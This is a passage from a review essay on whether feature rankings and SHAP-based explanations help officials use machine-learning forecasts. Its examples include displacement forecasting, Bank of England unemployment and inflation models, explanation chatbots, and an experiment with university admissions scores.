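Nair and colleagues report that the forecasting tool has about 100 active users a month and covers more than 25 countries, which together account for around 89% of displaced people. The council used the forecasts in annual planning for seven country operations, in its Global Displacement Report, and in an analysis of how COVID-19 might affect displacement. This is considerable use in a sector that usually relies on expert panels. But it doesn't show whether the forecasts improved the plans, or whether planners used the explanations too.

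The tests measured accuracy. In the pilot, the average error for forecasts one year ahead was 6.9% in Afghanistan and 8.1% in Myanmar, rising to 7.6% and 20.0% by the third year. In Afghanistan and other long crises, assuming that displacement will stay the same is hard to beat. After deployment, the developers compared Foresight with the expert projections in humanitarian response plans. Foresight was more accurate in nine of the thirteen countries with numerical projections. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least nine of thirteen comparisons about a quarter of the time.

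Nair and colleagues also describe a review in which the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data assessed the model's intended uses, technical quality, readiness and ethics. It is the only outside assessment they mention. The Centre relied on the developers' documentation of the model's performance in Afghanistan and Myanmar, and did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

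The system tends to underestimate displacement and predicts sudden surges poorly. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that it would have missed the flight of nearly a million people from Myanmar in 2017, during the Rohingya crisis. Planners could not have spotted that error from a list of drivers, because the model would have produced an equally plausible list for its low forecast.

The council has since moved closer to automatic decisions. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* describes a programme, running from April 2024 to December 2027, that uses forecasts to trigger early help in seven countries, including Ethiopia, South Sudan and Yemen. Triggers could make decisions easier to study. If an agency sets the forecast level for action in advance, researchers can count the false alarms and missed crises. They could also compare areas where staff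 see the forecast's drivers with areas where staff don't.

### The Bank of England's workflow

Central bank economists have gone further than most in adapting feature rankings to policy. In the Bank of England working paper *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph (2022) set out a three-step workflow, which is the full version of the method in Joseph's presentation. They use it to forecast how much US unemployment will change over the next year. Bank working papers present their authors' views, so the Bank does not necessarily make policy this way.

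The first step is to compare models, to see whether machine learning is accurate enough to justify using it. Buckmann and Joseph used ten indicators, including industrial production, share prices and recent changes in unemployment, and tested each model on the 359 months from January 1990 to November 2019. Gradient-boosted trees had an average error of 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for a very simple model that uses only past unemployment and 0.64 for ridge regression, a linear method.

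The trees' advantage over the simple model was therefore about 8%, and its statistical significance is doubtful. When Buckmann and Joseph adjusted the test for forecasts a year ahead, the random forest, another machine-learning method, was not significantly better than the model using past unemployment alone. The advantage also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. At one month, the simple model did as well as any, but at three years its error was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the random forest. A policymaker should see these comparisons before any feature ranking, because they show how much confidence the forecast deserves.

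In the second step, analysts divide each forecast into Shapley values and plot a feature's contributions against its values. A ranking would show only that share prices and past unemployment matter, but the plots also show how they affect the forecast. In the boosted trees, a large fall in share prices predicted a large rise in unemployment, while a large rise in share prices predicted only a small fall in unemployment. Linear regression has to use the same slope in both directions. A recent rise in unemployment raised the forecast most when it was moderate and less when it was large, probably because very large rises tend to come in recessions that are followed by recovery.

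Analysts then check whether different types of model have learned similar patterns. The machine-learning models largely had when they used ten hand-picked indicators, but with 97 indicators the patterns no longer matched well. A list of the ten highest-ranked features would then account for only 32% to 41% of the predictions in the three best models, and reaching 80% would take 39 to 53 features.

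The third step, Shapley regression, tests whether a feature's contributions correspond to what happened later. Analysts take the forecasts for months the model was not trained on and fit

$$y_t=\phi_0+\sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here yₜ is the actual change in unemployment, φ₀ is a constant, φₖ(xₜ) is the contribution of feature k to the forecast for month t, and εₜ is the part of the outcome the contributions don't account for. If βₖ is 1, outcomes moved as far as the feature's contributions implied. If βₖ is 2, they moved twice as far, so the model gave the feature too little weight. If βₖ is not clearly above zero, the feature may have moved the forecast without making it more accurate. The table shows each feature's share of the contributions and the test results for five of the ten features.

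| Feature | Share, boosted trees | β | p-value | Share, ridge regression | β | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 21.7% | 1.13 | <0.001 | 18.5% | 2.28 | <0.001 |
| Share prices (S&P 500) | 19.1% | 0.94 | <0.001 | 31.7% | 0.91 | <0.001 |
| Past unemployment | 17.5% | 1.44 | <0.001 | 3.1% | 9.79 | <0.001 |
| Business loans | 6.6% | 3.09 | <0.001 | 3.5% | 5.62 | 0.006 |
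| Personal income | 4% | −0.39 | 0.682 | 13.8% | −0.66 | 0.870 |

Personal income ranks fourth in the ridge regression, with nearly 14% of the contributions, but there is no evidence that those contributions pointed in the right direction. A policymaker who saw only the ranking would think income was one of the main signals. The boosted trees' ranking understates business loans. Their share of the contributions is small, but outcomes moved about three times as far as those contributions implied.

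Shapley regression therefore checks the patterns against outcomes, which a ranking does not do, although Buckmann and Joseph do not claim that the patterns are causal. The test also covers a particular period, and a relationship that held until 2019 may no longer hold.

Buckmann and Joseph label each chart and table with a suggested audience. Comparisons between models are mainly for analysts, the table of errors is for managers and decision-makers, and a chart of Shapley shares for the best model is for decision-makers. They think the calculation is hard to explain but the idea of a contribution is easy to understand. They did not test this on a committee, and the house-price experiment gives reason to doubt that readers would understand much beyond the order of the features.

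### Grouping contributions into demand and supply

A central banker needs to know why prices are rising, and she may not learn this from a chart of fifty indicators even if she reads it correctly. If people are spending more than the economy can produce, higher interest rates can reduce the pressure on prices. If the cause is a gas shortage, higher rates will not increase the gas supply, and the rate-setting committee has to weigh how long the shock will last and how much damage a rate rise would do.

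Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, argue that central banks need forecasts with an economic story for this reason, and because they have to explain their decisions to the public. They criticise relying on Shapley values alone, because a complex model produces complex explanations. An economist who wants to understand inflation in general, rather than one month's figure, has to study many values and how they interact.

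The same indicator can also signal either high or low inflation, depending on the cause. Strong economic activity may accompany high inflation when demand is booming, or low inflation when supply has improved. A ranking combines both cases into one position for activity, where the two effects may partly cancel out.

*Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025) presents a model of British inflation that uses more than 50 monthly indicators, sorted into blocks for the long-run trend, global and domestic demand, and global and domestic supply. Each small decision tree uses indicators from only one block, so indicators can interact within a block but not across blocks. The forecast adds each block's separate contribution to the 2% inflation target. If the trend adds 1 percentage point, demand 0.5 and supply 3, the forecast is 6.5%.

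Activity indicators appear in both the demand and supply blocks. In the demand blocks, higher activity can only raise predicted inflation, and in the supply blocks it can only lower it. Without these rules, the model missed the fall in demand during the 2008 financial crisis. The constrained model attributed the recent surge in inflation mainly to global supply shocks, with some pressure from a tight labour market. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of less structured machine-learning models, so the clearer explanation apparently came with little loss of accuracy.

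Grouping features into blocks also reduces the problem of correlated features splitting the credit, because a reader can look at the total for a block. The problem remains where blocks overlap. Buckmann and colleagues found that blocks trained earlier tended to get a larger share of the credit, although supply remained the main driver of the recent surge in every order they used.

The demand-and-supply explanation also depends partly on assumptions. The economists decided which indicators count as supply and in which direction each may act, so the results cannot confirm those decisions. If the model agrees with a committee's own economic theory, the committee could easily mistake that agreement for independent evidence. Job-centre counsellors were more confident when the listed features matched their views, and a demand-and-supply chart designed to match economists' views might also make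 economists more confident.

### Challenging a forecast or acting on its drivers

Supporters of feature rankings argue that policymakers need them to challenge a forecast. Buckmann and Joseph point out that a model can pick up accidental patterns, and that people often need to understand the model to notice them. Suppose a ranking shows that a forecast of rising unemployment depends mostly on a fall in share prices. A committee member who knows that a few technology companies caused the fall can ask for the forecast without share prices, which she would not know to do if she saw only the predicted unemployment rate.

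This argument is plausible when the member can put her question to an analyst, as central bankers usually can. The ranking then gives them something specific to discuss, and direct contact with modellers was among the things users of epidemic forecasts valued most. The argument is weaker for an official who receives the list by email. She cannot rerun the model, and many serious errors, such as Foresight's failure to predict sudden surges, leave the ranking looking normal. Analysts are better placed to find errors, since they can compare models and test contributions against outcomes before the policymaker sees anything.

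Critics reply that a ranking can lead policymakers to act on a feature that predicts the outcome but doesn't cause it. A government that saw share prices ranked near the top in an unemployment forecast could spend money supporting the stock market and leave unemployment unchanged. The risk seems real, because policymakers want to know what their actions will do. The projected impact of interventions was the most popular measure in the epidemic survey, and Foresight's users asked about causes. Most participants in the house-price experiment read causal effects into charts that didn't show them. Foresight's scenarios may encourage this mistake even more than a ranking does, since a user can raise governance by 2% on the screen and see the forecast displacement fall.

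Nobody has measured the benefit or the harm of feature rankings in policymakers, and how the two compare depends on the decision. A refugee agency deciding how many tents to buy needs an accurate forecast of how many people will be displaced, with a range. It can still buy the right number if it misreads what is driving them from their homes. An agency trying to prevent displacement has to choose between programmes such as food aid and mediation, and misreading the drivers could lead it to spend its whole budget on the wrong one. It needs evidence of what each programme achieves, and a ranking of predictors can at most suggest which programmes to evaluate.

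## Changes to explanations that have been tested

Researchers have tried to make explanations more useful by choosing clearer features, putting the results into words, letting readers ask questions and involving officials in the design. Most of their tests measured whether people liked the new version. One large experiment measured comprehension. Another experiment tracked experts' real decisions, but it varied the score they saw and kept the explanation the same.

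| Change | Problem it addresses | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Features that readers understand | Readers don't know what a listed feature is | Ratings and preferences |
| Written summaries | Readers find SHAP charts difficult | Ratings |
| A chatbot that points out an explanation's limits | Readers draw conclusions the explanation can't support | Comprehension |
| A chatbot for energy forecasts | Dashboards take skill to use | Answers to look-up questions, and ratings |
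| Design workshops | Tools don't suit officials' work | What officials asked for |
| A score from one of two models, chosen at random | Decisions may depend on arbitrary modelling choices | Experts' decisions |

### Features that readers recognise

A feature's rank is of little use to a reader who doesn't understand the feature. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this problem by selecting understandable features before training the model. They used one dataset about customers leaving a telecoms company and another about the body measurements of smokers and non-smokers. About 30 people rated how well they understood each feature. The researchers then shortlisted the eight or nine features that predicted best and kept the five that people understood best. A comparison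 model used the five strongest predictors.

For smoking, the comparison model used a liver enzyme, serum creatinine, height, gender and haemoglobin. The clearer model used age and weight instead of the liver enzyme and creatinine. In both datasets, the two models differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for the two groups, such as smokers and non-smokers.

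Limiting the model to five features may reduce accuracy more than choosing familiar features does. A smoking model with all 24 features had a balanced accuracy of about 83%, compared with 75.5% for the clearer five-feature model. The two models had different settings, so this comparison is rough. The advantage of a five-feature model is that the list can show every feature it uses.

The researchers used a fixed template to turn each prediction's SHAP values into a few sentences. In one test, 59 people rated these explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations using the clearer features scored about 1.0 point higher for the telecoms data and 0.1 higher for smoking, and neither difference was significant. In a second test, 60 other people saw two explanations of the same prediction side by side and picked the one they understood better. They chose the explanation with the clearer features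 in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telecoms data and 200 of 300 for smoking.

People probably notice a small difference more easily when they see both versions together, but an official will normally see only one. Neither test asked questions with right answers, though Rossberg and colleagues suggest doing this as a next step. Recognising a feature is also only part of understanding its role. For example, few people could explain why height helps to predict smoking, even though everybody knows what height is.

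### Written summaries

People who struggle with SHAP charts may find the same information easier to read as text. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built a program that uses ChatGPT to write explanations of SHAP values and charts. The program also gives ChatGPT plain names for the features, background on the model, and the reader's language and expertise. They tried it with a model that predicts liver disease, mainly from blood tests. Five lay people and two doctors rated how well they understood three versions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

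| Version | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart and general text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart and tailored text | 3.28 | 4.20 |

For lay people, adding any text made more difference than tailoring the text. But the study had only seven participants, and they rated their own understanding rather than taking a test.

A language model can also add claims that the numbers don't support. In one patient's explanation, a high level of the enzyme GGT had raised the predicted risk by 0.20. ChatGPT added that this might indicate liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The prediction model had no data on drinking. Medical texts often mention GGT and alcohol together, so a language model trained on them will readily connect the two. Similarly, a summary for the man over 56 could add that employers are reluctant to hire older workers. That may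 be true, but nobody calculated it from his record, and a counsellor couldn't distinguish it from the sentences based on SHAP values.

ChatGPT also sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual, so Dwiyanti and colleagues programmed in instructions that define these terms and state that the output is a prediction, not a diagnosis. Even with these instructions, ChatGPT mentioned alcohol. Lay readers, who gained most from the text, are also the least likely to recognise such an addition.

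Giving the language model less to write reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a template for most of the text and a language model only for the final conclusion. Their "data stories" explained predicted house prices in Boston. Each story included the SHAP chart and gave the prediction and the user's question, then the feature contributions, then a conclusion.

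The researchers gave each of two questionnaires to 200 respondents. One was about why the model had not predicted a different price, and the other was about what would happen if some features changed. The researchers removed people who had answered too quickly or given the same answer throughout, which left 379 questionnaires. Respondents rated both a story and a SHAP chart, in random order. The table shows how many agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

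| Statement | Why not another price: story | Chart | What if features changed: story | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 76.1% | 66.0% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| Fits the context and common sense | 84.0% | 73.9% | 84.3% | 72.3% |
| Useful for answering the question | 85.6% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 75.9% |

The average rating for ease of understanding rose by only about 0.15 on a five-point scale. Nobody tested whether respondents had understood the stories correctly, and the story printed in the paper contains a mistake. The language model wrote that the higher prediction "mainly stems from" three features whose contributions add up to zero. The number of rooms lowered the predicted price by $1,770, while the other two features raised it by $1,020 and $750. The remaining features must therefore account for the whole difference from the average price.

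The template had given the language model the three largest contributions, which it apparently treated as the reasons for the high price. When the same model was run on the same case in a mode that reasons step by step before answering, its output described other outcomes as "statistically less supported", although SHAP values don't measure how likely other prices are. If the questionnaire used the printed story, most respondents found a wrong explanation easy to understand and useful. An agency could avoid this mistake by having ordinary software work out the conclusion from all the contributions. The software could also check that the text gives the right direction for every feature.

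Language models can also make forecasts themselves, and they give prose reasons instead of feature contributions. Readers then have no contributions to check the text against, and the reasons may not describe how the model arrived at its forecast. The ratings of ContextualSHAP and data stories don't show whether such reasons help people judge a language model's own forecasts, because in both cases the text described another model's predictions. Researchers could test this by showing one group the forecast alone, a second group the forecast with its reasons, and a third group the forecast with reasons written for a different forecast. They could then compare how often each group relied on forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

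### Pointing out what an explanation can't answer

Clearer text doesn't help when readers want information that isn't in the explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine lay people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one applicant's score would change as a single feature changes.

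Participants mostly understood what each explanation showed, but they also drew conclusions it didn't support. Four of the nine used the SHAP values to work out how the score would change if a feature increased. All nine used the ICE curves to rank the features, usually by assuming that a steeper curve meant a more important feature.

Giving participants all three explanations at once did little to correct these mistakes. Participants tended to rely on the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. One participant read about the SHAP values but still wanted to rank features by the ICE curves, because nobody had explained why the curves couldn't be used for that.

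Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. Suppose a counsellor asks what the risk for the man over 56 would be if he had been out of work for only a month. The chatbot would explain that the contribution of 0.175 from length of unemployment doesn't show this, and then run the forecasting model with the new value. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, while ordinary software calculates the numbers.

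The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people. Each person saw either SHAP values or ICE curves, in one of three versions. The first had only a short note about what the explanation showed, the second had a chatbot that explained its limits, and the third had the full chatbot. People with a chatbot practised on two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each.

The chatbot was then removed, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. "Cannot tell from this explanation" was always an option, and it was the right answer to six of the ten. The table shows the share of correct answers.

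| Questions | Short note only | Chatbot explains limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP values, not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People with SHAP values did better on the answerable questions when they had a chatbot. They would have done worse if the chatbots had only taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. People with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study than those with only a note, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time. The extra time doesn't explain why people did better with the full chatbot than with the limited one, since both groups took about equally long.

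Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between the three versions, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the improvement. People whose chatbot explained only the limits rated the SHAP values as less detailed than people who had just the note did, because they had learned what was missing. An agency that chose between these two versions by their ratings for detail could easily pick the one that left people with more misunderstandings.

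About 78% of the questions participants typed went beyond what the explanation contained, according to an approximate count by a language model.

Even with the full chatbot, people missed about a third of the questions that the SHAP values couldn't answer. The test also came straight after the practice and didn't involve any decisions. The credit example is also favourable, because an applicant who wants a higher limit has good reason to ask what would raise the score, whereas a jobseeker needs a job, which a better score won't get him. If a counsellor asks whether a training course would help him, the chatbot can explain that the SHAP values don't show this, but it may have nothing to offer instead. In that case, the results for the limited chatbot may be a better guide to what the agency can expect.

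*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for people who find dashboards awkward. The chatbot answers questions about a model that forecasts a building's hourly energy use from the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and past use. Three energy specialists each answered five questions with a dashboard and five similar ones with the chatbot. Together they got 14 of 15 right with the dashboard and all 15 with the chatbot. All three used the dashboard first, so they had some practice before using the chatbot.

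The specialists gave the chatbot top marks for ease of use and said they would use such a tool again. But the tasks mostly required finding a number, such as the prediction for a given hour, and nobody had to decide how to run the building.

Chatbots can also misinterpret questions. In a separate test with 100 requests, the best language model chose exactly the right calculations 94% of the time and the weakest 74%. When a chatbot picks the wrong calculation, the user may get a correct answer to a different question without noticing.

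### Designing with officials

Developers can avoid some problems by asking officials what they need before building a tool. For *Explaining It Your Way*, Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024) held a one-day workshop with five staff from the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund. All five used OTT, the predecessor of OTT2, which predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within 180 days and lists the factors behind the prediction. They described a typical working day, listed the problems they had and designed a better screen on paper.

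The participants trusted OTT, partly because it usually agreed with them and partly because they trusted its developers. But they rarely mentioned its predictions to clients. One said she would not use them in a meeting, because being unable to explain the reasons would make a bad impression.

Both groups of participants independently wanted explanations as text, because their software already had plenty of charts and they could copy text into a client's action plan. They wanted to open an explanation only when they needed it, so they would not lose the overview. They also asked for suggestions they could add to the plan with one click, a way to correct OTT with their own knowledge, and courses on how it works.

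Developers might not have thought of these useful requests, but a method such as SHAP cannot meet all of them. The participants wanted to know how a client could "improve the prediction", and some of the explanations they wrote were causal. In one draft, they wrote that living in a rural area without a driving licence statistically lowers a client's chance of finding a job. In another, they gave the reason that fewer workplaces were within reach, but OTT does not establish whether distance is keeping this client out of work. A developer who built what the participants had drawn would put such unsupported claims on the screen.

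The workshop produced two paper prototypes, which show what five people from one department wanted. It did not test whether the prototypes would help them make better decisions. Involving officials can reveal that an explanation is in the wrong place or takes too long to read, but someone who knows the model still has to check that the explanation is true.

### Training, feedback and deciding first

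Agencies can also train officials instead of changing what the screen shows. The Estonian workshop seems to have worked partly as training, since one participant said afterwards that she understood better how OTT supported her and would probably use it more. The Explanation Navigator experiment provides firmer evidence that people can learn an explanation's limits. Participants didn't have the chatbot during the test, so they must have remembered what they had learned from it, though officials would have to remember it for months. The Titanic study included a SHAP tutorial and the child-protection trial included practice cases, but neither study can show the effect of this training because every participant received it.

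The evidence on feedback has the same problem. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback to all their participants, so their experiment can't show what difference the feedback made.

Feedback is also harder to give at a job centre than in an experiment. The counsellor has to wait a year to learn whether someone became long-term unemployed, and the help that person received may have changed the outcome. Suppose she accepts a man's high-risk label, the agency offers him a course, and he finds work in three months. The label will look wrong, even if he found work only because of the course. A counsellor who saw many such cases could learn to distrust accurate warnings. She would get more reliable feedback by practising on old cases in which the jobseekers had received only standard help.

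An agency could also ask officials to record their own judgement before they see the forecast, so that the forecast doesn't influence their first impression. All participants did this in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues and in the Dutch policing experiment. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so neither can show whether deciding first reduces overreliance.

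Recording officials' first judgements would still help an agency evaluate its model, though it would add a step to every case. The records would show directly where officials and the model disagree, which Wan and colleagues had to infer from the decisions of other counsellors.

### When two good models disagree

An official who sees a single score also won't know that an equally accurate model could have given the same person a different one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects real decisions at a selective American university.

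The researchers trained two models on slightly different records of past admissions. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10 based on their predicted chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model. This was fairer than deliberately showing officers the lower score for some applicants, because neither model was known to be worse.

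Showing officers the higher of the two scores did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. Lee and colleagues think the officers treated the score as one factor among many, including essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities. The officers may also have paid it little attention. Every application came with a score, so the experiment can't show whether having one made any difference.

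The result is reassuring for applicants who happened to get the lower score, but a score that hardly affects decisions can't improve them much. The experiment can't show whether the officers chose well, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

The study didn't test a display of uncertainty either, since officers weren't choosing between a single score and a range. A range would probably have changed little in this setting, because even a different score had so little effect. In the survey of epidemic forecast users, many respondents said that showing uncertainty made them more confident, but their answers aren't a measure of their decisions.

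Arbitrary differences between models could matter more where officials follow the score more closely. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores. At the job centres, the model's label stood unless a counsellor replaced it, so a label that depended on a minor modelling choice could easily become the final decision.

An agency could test whether a warning helps in such cases. It could use the 25 models that Caraker and colleagues recommend for a stable ranking to check how stable a label is as well. Some counsellors would see only "high risk", while others would also see that, for example, 14 of the 25 models agreed. The agency could then compare how often each group kept labels that turned out to be wrong.
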